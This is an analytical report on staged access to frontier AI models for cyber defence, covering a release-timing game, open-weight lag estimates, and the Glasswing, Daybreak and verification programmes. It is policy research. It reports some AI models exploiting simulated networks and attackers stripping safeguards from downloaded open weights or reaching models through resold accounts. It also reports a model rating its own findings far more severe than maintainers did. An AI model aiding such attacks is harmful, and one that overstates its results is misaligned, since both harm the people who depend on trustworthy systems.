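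The same numbers show why the lab might release the model to the defender first. Let the old model have the 50% success rate and the new one succeed every time, and assume that each race takes exactly its average time. One ninth of users install the patch in each round after it ships. An attacker who is ready by then does 8/9 + 7/9 + … + 1/9 = 4 units of damage while they install it, plus one unit for every round spent ready before shipping. Leaving out the attacker's alternative route, the results are:

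| Lab's choice | Defender ships | Attacker is ready | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | After 7 rounds | After 4 rounds | 7 |
| Public release | After 4 rounds | After 2 rounds | 6 |
| Defender first | After 4 rounds | After 4 rounds | 4 |

Public release reduces the damage by one unit compared with an embargo, and releasing to the defender first reduces it by three. Four rounds of exclusive access are enough in this case, since both sides have finished by then. All the remaining damage comes from slow installation. If users took three rounds to install the patch instead of nine, the damage would fall from four units to one, so faster updates could prevent as much damage as the head start.

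### Estimates for real models

To apply the game to real models, Landolt and colleagues set each round at seven days. According to industry figures, the software sector takes an average of about 63 days, or nine rounds, to fix a flaw, so they set ρ at about 0.11.

Landolt and colleagues estimated a model's chance of completing each step in a week, which nobody can observe directly, by prompting GPT-5.1 to answer as five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave it benchmark results and the makers' documentation for five models, and averaged the answers. On these estimates, the chance of preparing an exploit in a given week rose from 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 26% with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026. The chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%.

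Putting the panel's averages into the formula for average time gives these figures for a single flaw when both sides have the same model:

| Model | Rounds until the defender ships | Rounds until the attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |

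The defender finishes first with the two oldest models, despite having more steps, because the panel rated those models very poor at preparing exploits. The attacker is ahead from Opus 4.5 onwards. The case for a head start therefore depends on how fast models improve at each task as well as on how many steps each side has. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender needs 10.2 rounds and the attacker 11.7. The defender's lead is then about a week and a half on average, so the attacker will still win many races.

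In the full game, with two flaws to repair, Landolt and colleagues found that better models helped the defender little when both sides had them. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. They compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in place. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone raised the defender's welfare to −9.47.

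The lab's best choice for Mythos Preview was a window of 24 rounds, or 168 days. This improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release. Subtracting the assumed delay cost of 0.05 per round, or 1.20 in total, leaves a net gain of 2.28.

Landolt and colleagues then tested how much the answer depended on the panel's estimates. For each new model they drew 150 sets of success rates from the range of the panel's answers and solved a simpler game with one flaw. Releasing to the defender first was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws:

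| New model and the one before it | Draws in which defender-first release was best | Median window | Fall in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, after GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5, after o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6, after Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The case was weakest for Opus 4.6, which the panel rated only slightly above its predecessor. Its median window was 11 weeks, only one week shorter than Mythos Preview's, but the head start reduced attacks by less.

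### How far to trust the 168 days

The percentages probably understate the uncertainty. All five experts on the panel were the same AI model with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, and sampling from the range of their answers can't reveal those.

The cost of delay is even less certain. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they chose 0.05 from the range of costs that gave an intermediate window in a test case. For Mythos Preview, a defender-first release remained best at every cost they examined, but the best window got shorter as the cost rose. A 24-round window gains 3.48 in welfare, or 0.145 per round, so it would be worse than immediate public release if delay cost the lab more than 0.145 per round. A shorter window might still be worthwhile.

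The best window also depends on the number of flaws. For Mythos Preview it was 12 rounds with one flaw and 24 with two, and the game could handle no more than three. Real defenders face far more. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Large organisations repair many flaws at the same time, so the window needn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws, but the game can't be used to work out how long it should be.

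Some of the game's simplifications favour one side. The defender can see how far the attacker has got, which real defenders usually can't. The attacker cares only about doing damage, not the expense, so the game may exaggerate the harm. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither assumption changes the basic result, because the protection comes from the difference in ability.

A broader objection is that the number of steps is only one of many differences between attack and defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers can choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn concluded that the field was too varied to say in general which side AI would help.

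The game also has only one defender, who always gets the new model. In practice a lab chooses some defenders and leaves out others, and it delays everyone who wants the model for medicine or teaching. The lab's payoff in the game doesn't include the losses of the excluded defenders or the delayed users. It does include the full benefit to the defender, which a real lab may weigh less when a delay is costing it sales. Landolt and colleagues accept that a real lab might choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

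Anthropic put a public version of a Mythos-class model on sale less than three months after launching Mythos Preview in April. A 168-day window would have lasted until September or October. The actual gap was close to the 12 weeks recommended in the game for a single flaw, but the public version had safeguards, an option the game does not include.

### When a rival catches up

The lab in the game decides when the attacker gets a better model. Real labs have competitors, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work.

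Early users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had only a few weeks with a model that no rival could match. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, April 2026. According to Digital Today, British government tests found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest cybersecurity tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

The pace didn't slow afterwards. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that ran those tests, built harder networks over the following months. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had stronger security than the one used in April, and its builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in.

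A rival's model helps attackers only if its safeguards don't stop them from using it for attacks. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. If safeguards work, chosen users with a less restricted version keep some of their advantage after general release. Their head start then lasts until someone offers a model with the same ability but without effective safeguards, most likely an open-weight model.

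### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,800 times that of GPT-2. It is too large to run on an ordinary computer, but organisations with enough hardware can run it themselves.

K3 launched as the White House was taking more control over who could use American models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that K3 had matched or beaten Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." He objected that other countries wouldn't follow American rules, so restrictions would mainly slow American companies. But Axios' *China's open-weight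 Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been out for only hours and that early tests might overstate its reliability in real work.

The results of K3's cybersecurity tests were more mixed. Before Moonshot released the weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model together. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that K3 completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it a way into the network. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20, while K3 produced none, according to The Decoder.

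A success rate of one in ten is worrying because ten attempts, if independent, would produce at least one success 65% of the time. But a real company might notice the early failures, whereas the simulated network had no defenders.

Other researchers have measured the lag as the age of the closed models that the best open-weight models can match. AISI regards this period as time for defenders to prepare. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI tracks the lag with its own indexes of test results. Barry used one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a broader one covers general ability.

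On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with one that Anthropic had released in June. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a shorter lag on a general index.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
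| AISI, July | Separate cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Separate cybersecurity tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Three harder simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months to publication of the weights |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
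| EconoTimes | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Open-weight models seem to catch up faster in general ability than in cybersecurity. A maker that uses a general index to decide how long a head start lasts might therefore end it earlier than necessary. Even for a single model, the measured gap depends on the test. EconoTimes noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a different general index.

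An open-weight model can match an older closed model and still trail the frontier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but well below the strongest American models. AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's December tests suggest that open-weight models did repeat it, and that the lag stayed about the same.

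A 168-day window, about five and a half months, would fit within a seven-month lag but outlast a four-month one. If fixing a flaw takes 63 days, the average in the software sector, a defender who wants users protected before the window closes has about three and a half months to find the flaw and produce the patch.

### Imitation, resale and unauthorised access

Competitors can also catch up by distillation, training their own models on the answers a better model gives its customers. The maker therefore has to monitor each new group of users for this. A long private stage might delay imitation by keeping most of those answers away from competitors.

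It is unclear how much imitation has shortened the lag. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from models whose safeguards blocked requests for exploits, K3 would have learned general skills without the most dangerous ones. This is a hypothesis, and K3 might instead have had less training on exploits. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards on a public model protect the head start by hindering both attackers and imitators.

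Attackers can also reach a closed model through someone else's access. An account holder may resell it, an employee may misuse it, or a criminal may steal it. The risk grows with the number of early users. Suppose a maker gives 50 organisations access for six months, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so is 26%, or 95% if the monthly chance is 1%.

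Adding users gets more software repaired but can shorten the head start. The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. If the maker notices that an account is being misused, it can close the account, and usage limits restrict what an intruder can do in the meantime, but the maker can't recall stolen weights.

Defenders can also shorten their own lead by publishing patches. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that attackers now need hours, rather than days or weeks, to turn a patch into an exploit. In their game with two flaws, up to 54% of attacks relied on a published patch when users were slow to install it. A maker might therefore decide when to end the head start based on how many users have installed the patches, because many users can still be exposed after a long list of patches has been published.

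### The British warning of November 2026

Some attackers don't need the newest model. On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which warns about attackers who use software that lets AI models carry out much of an attack by themselves. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen more of these attacks since September. It attributed their low cost largely to easily obtained attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

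AISI's cost figures fit the agency's account. In AISI's July tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Opus got further into the network, but that matters less if the attacker is looking for the few organisations that are easy to break into.

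The NCSC found that the attackers were using no new weaknesses, and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A head start with a frontier model can do little for an organisation that ignores available patches. It is more useful for finding unknown flaws, especially in software that many organisations share, where one repair can protect them all.

Martin also reported that David Chismon, a co-author of the NCSC's warning, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences weren't yet reliable enough. This is a reason to give defenders time, but they need both a better model to find flaws and people to test and install repairs.

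A maker can also keep a restriction in place after it has stopped working. In June, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on three test networks, has been available to download since November. Refusing Mythos 5 to a hospital or a volunteer programmer now does little to keep that level of ability from attackers, who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and remove its safeguards.

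## Access by invitation in Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview by invitation, not through bidding or a queue. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, it gave a group of organisations a model that nobody else could buy and asked them to use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic named 11 outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). To explain the restriction, Anthropic described flaws that the model had found with almost no human help. A 27-year-old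 flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

### Credits, permitted work and duties

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or up to $2 million per member if shared equally among about 50 members. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, just over three times the November rate for Fable 5.2. Price would therefore eventually limit how much members used the model, but it did not determine who became a member.

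The company also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million.

Members could examine open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic expected them to search source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run simulated attacks on their own systems. In return, they were to share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose.

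The duty to share is loose, partly for good reason. A company that publishes an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and one that describes its weaknesses to a fellow member may be revealing them to a competitor. But outsiders can't tell whether a member shared everything it safely could or almost nothing.

### From invitation list to top tier

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

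Members moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 over the summer, after an interruption caused by the June export-control directive. In August Anthropic also began offering the new model's results without direct access to the model. It arranged for security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products, where a customer might receive a suggested patch but couldn't ask for an exploit. Businesses on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code at ordinary token rates. Both routes reach defenders who were never invited, and an attacker who gets into such a product can do less with it than with the model itself.

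Glasswing was invitation-only for six months. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with the Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals apply to join, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members moved into the program's most permissive tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government review applicants for that tier together, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Members get new models as they appear, so in December 2026 they still had an advantage over ordinary customers, but other organisations could apply to join them.

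### How Anthropic chose its members

The broad criterion Anthropic has published is how much damage an attack on a member's software could do. It estimated that for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic promised to prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in later rounds.

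The company did not name the 150. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cited sources who said they included Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company. Techzine cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also joined.

Anthropic did not explain in either announcement how it arrived at the figure of 100 million, how it compared candidates, or how many it turned down. It may have chosen Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they sell its models through their cloud services, or because they run a large share of the world's software. Without a published ranking, Anthropic has little evidence to offer anyone who accuses it of favoring some companies over their competitors.

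Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Such a body could at least publish its reasons for admitting one security company and not another. It would still depend on the model's developer to agree to supply the model and to explain how dangerous it was.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. It is separate from Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for defenders who apply and pass checks. Daybreak relies more on companies that protect others, whereas Glasswing began with companies that would mostly secure their own code. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had signed up 16 large security providers, including IBM, CrowdStrike, Accenture, KPMG, Cisco and Sophos.

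Prospective partners apply to Daybreak through a form, and OpenAI follows up if the proposed work is a good fit. Daybreak is therefore less closed than Glasswing was at its launch, though OpenAI still decides who gets in. Partners can build the models into their products, or have trained staff use the models and give customers the results. OpenAI asks for narrow, authorised uses with monitoring and human review.

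The programme has two tiers. As Morris, in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*, explains, Blue provides the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for security work, while Red provides specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. The difference is large. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for how often each model completes requests typical of defenders who analyse code or look for flaws:

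| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Joining Daybreak at the Blue level changes almost nothing on these requests. The number of Daybreak partners is therefore a poor measure of how many defenders can use OpenAI's strongest abilities. The figures also mainly measure whether a model will do the work, so a model that stops refusing could still do it badly.

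| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 50 at first, then some 150 more, mostly makers of widely used software and infrastructure operators | Security vendors and consultancies, including 16 large providers |
| Way in | Anthropic's choice until October 2026, application since | Interest form and OpenAI's review |
| Models | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 and its successors | GPT-5.6 Sol in Blue, specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber in Red |
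| Main use | Members' own code and open-source code | Products and services for the partners' customers |
| Main terms | Defensive work, shared lessons, security requirements | Narrow authorised uses, monitoring, human review |

The two programmes have grown more alike. Since August Anthropic has also worked through security vendors, and Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both programmes. In June OpenAI extended Daybreak from finding flaws to fixing them. It told ITPro that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone", and Glasswing's results support this.

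### What members found

Mozilla has the clearest success. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. CyberScoop reported both results in June.

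Anthropic later surveyed members and counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. Only some members answered, and fewer than half of those reported how many flaws they had patched. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how many flaws members found than of how many they fixed.

Outsiders can follow one part of the work, Anthropic's own search for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, through a public ledger. The ledger names a project only after the project has fixed the flaw. By 22 May, according to a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches.

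### VulnCheck's count in November

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims several times. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he started from Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which 7,349 had reached the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave the breakdown:

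| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Since early September the total had grown by almost 12,000 findings, and the number marked fixed by 15. Garrity called the figures damning. But the ledger undercounts fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 findings for which maintainers had released a patch, including cases where they had never replied to the report. The fixing rate depends heavily on which figures one uses:

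- 217 fixed out of all 37,966 findings: 0.6%
- 217 fixed out of 5,083 reported or fixed: 4.3%
- 629 patched out of 5,087 reported: 12.4%

The last is the fairest measure of how maintainers responded, because they can't respond to reports they haven't received, but it is still low. Some of the delay is probably because maintainers have had little time to respond, since the ledger gained 4,613 entries between September and November and many of those reports may have been recent.

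The ledger also leaves out what members fix in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217, so the ledger can't contain them all. VulnCheck's review therefore covers Anthropic's open-source reporting and is a poor guide to what Microsoft or Cisco did with the model.

Its criticism of quality is harder to dismiss. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are true positives (real flaws), but this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms checked, about 17% of the total. The figure also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. In 18 other cases, maintainers had already patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

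Results were worse for curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings, only one of which proved to be a vulnerability, and it was of low severity. By November, curl had assessed 25 of a later batch of reports from Anthropic. It rejected 19, and the other six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, and its code is unusually well tested, but it rejected far more reports than the 94% success rate in outside review would suggest.

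Each of these critics and promoters has something to sell. Anthropic sells the model, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws. They mostly agree on the raw numbers but disagree about which ratios to calculate from them.

### What the numbers can't show without a comparison

The results show that Mythos-class models find many real flaws, including some that people had missed for decades, but they don't show how many of those flaws would have gone undetected if Anthropic had chosen other members or given the same members an ordinary model.

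*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) comes closest to measuring a wider effect. CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing fits Glasswing, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 also in April, and the publicity around Mythos may have led companies to look harder with whatever tools they had. More disclosures also don't necessarily mean less risk, since users have to install the patches.

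Mozilla had used an older model on the same browser, so its result is better evidence of the newer model's ability than a total with no comparison. But computing and staff time may also have differed, and Mozilla is a well-organised team that was able to fix what it found.

Other bug-finding efforts allow only a rough comparison. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 open-source codebases in an AI-assisted initiative, with 466 fixes accepted, or 23%. KIberblick says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, each of which it checked before reporting. Both rates are higher than Anthropic's 12.4%, perhaps because of better checking, easier bugs, more willing maintainers or more time.

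The number of attacks is just as ambiguous. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, and told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the total number of exploited flaws wasn't rising from year to year. The low number might mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders patched them in time, which was the purpose of the programme. VulnCheck found a similar rate, 14 in 1,061, for all AI-discovered flaws in the first half of the year, and about the same for flaws in general.

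Anthropic could have learned more from the June expansion by approving all 150 organisations but drawing lots to decide which 75 started in June and which in September. By September, the difference between the two groups in flaws fixed, time taken to fix them and successful attacks would have been a fair estimate of what three months of access achieved. The delay would have put the later group at a disadvantage, which would have been hard to justify for a power company under attack, but easier if Anthropic lacked the staff to bring in everyone at once anyway.

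### Why choose software makers first

The best argument for Glasswing's choice of members is that one repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. If a software maker with access fixes a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations run, and 30% of them install the patch within a month, the fix protects 3,000 organisations in that time. A hospital with access that fixes a flaw in a system built only for itself protects one organisation, so it would need to find thousands of such flaws, or far more dangerous ones, to do as much good.

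Giving software makers access first also keeps the group small, which limits the risk of a leak. The maker of a program is usually the only one who can repair it properly, so a hospital that found a flaw in its patient-record software would usually have to report it and wait for a fix.

The argument is weaker for dangers that no software maker can remove, such as weak passwords in a hospital, a badly designed network or a ten-year-old machine that nobody dares to update. Another patch also adds little protection against the familiar weaknesses in the NCSC's November warning.

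Choosing participants by reach can also select people with very little time. Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used code, and every report takes hours of their time whether or not it is right. If each finding took four hours to check, Anthropic's 37,966 findings would keep about 76 people busy full time for a year. At $100 an hour, that work would cost about $15 million, nearly four times what Anthropic donated in April.

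Anthropic has been open about this shortage. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws. Its new OSS Scanner gives projects free scans on request, and nearly 5,000 unchecked reports went to maintainers who wanted everything at once. Letting maintainers opt in is better than sending them many reports they didn't request, but it moves the checking from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million for open-source security in model credits. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches and sort reports, but not for the person who decides whether to accept them.

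The pressure may increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027, instead of the usual 90 days. Faster disclosure protects users if a fix arrives in time, but otherwise leaves them exposed.

### Hospitals and utilities that can't use access

In 2025, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon proposed something like Glasswing, and their examples of suitable members included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. In *Beyond Glasswing*, published on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) still wanted software makers in the first group, but argued that access alone would waste much of the head start because the defenders who most need help often can't use a model.

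The concern was for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run old systems they can't easily switch off and compete for security staff with banks that pay more. Even a good patch needs testing, because a faulty one can stop a hospital's systems just as an attack can. Until now, many of these organisations have been protected because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could quickly end that protection.

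A login and some credits would do little for a water company with nobody to supervise the tool. Ee and Kraprayoon don't expect the market to fill the gap soon, because these customers are few, varied and short of money, and security vendors earn more elsewhere. They want a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It would have three parts:

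- **Triage:** Decide whom to help first, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with the software and devices that many sectors share.
- **Translation:** Turn models into tools that suit a particular workplace, and test them on replicas of its control systems before they touch the real ones.
- **Distribution:** Send engineers to work alongside the operators, perhaps through a national service programme.

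One precedent for the second part is UPGRADE, a US government research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give vendors a reason to build them.

AI companies have since adopted parts of this plan. Daybreak's managed services let customers benefit from a model that somebody else operates. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that offers on-site engineers as well as models, and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Security vendors can reach the hospitals that already pay them. But Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals that buy no such service, and a few teams of engineers can visit only a small share of those.

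The main difficulty with their remedy is time. Ee and Kraprayoon assumed that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and later estimates for cybersecurity were mostly between four and seven months. They also say that training enough skilled people could take years. A programme begun when a new model appears would therefore come too late to use that model's head start over open-weight models. Governments would have to pay for the engineers and test sites before they knew which model the hospitals would need them for.

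## Access by application, identity checks and tiers

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which any security professional could apply to join. Anthropic invited the first Glasswing members two months later, and began taking applications for its own Cyber Verification Program in April. Both companies sell an ordinary model to everyone, block requests that look dangerous, and lift some of those blocks for customers who pass checks.

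AI companies check customers because a request often reveals little about its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this before repairing a product, and a thief might type it after stealing the code. The model can't refuse the thief without also obstructing the programmer if it has only the request to go on.

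### Trusted Access for Cyber

At first, the scheme let individuals who passed an automated identity check do security work with fewer refusals, and it gave a small number of invited organisations more permissive models. Approval did not allow anyone to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission.

In April OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. Users in the top tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code, which helps when the software may be malware. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and said it didn't want to decide centrally who could defend themselves. But it first gave the new model to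 a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Trusted Access now carries the Daybreak name and uses the Blue and Red tiers introduced in August. It covers a customer's internal security work, while the Daybreak partner programme covers services for others. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Fair-minded reviewers could easily disagree about the last criterion. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

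At the end of November, the tiers gave access to these models:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
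| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra therefore loses the benefit of having been vetted. Blue does so little for the riskiest requests because OpenAI has two layers of protection. Separate systems screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the screening, while GPT-5.6-Cyber's training makes it refuse less. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes writing shorter reports.

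In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. Since September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. Approved organisations must turn on the extra abilities for particular users or projects, and may not pass them on to customers.

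### The Cyber Verification Program and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's programme began as a form for people whose legitimate security work Claude kept blocking. It was free and covered the Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has also covered Mythos models and has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Default limit on users | Target time for a decision |
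|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

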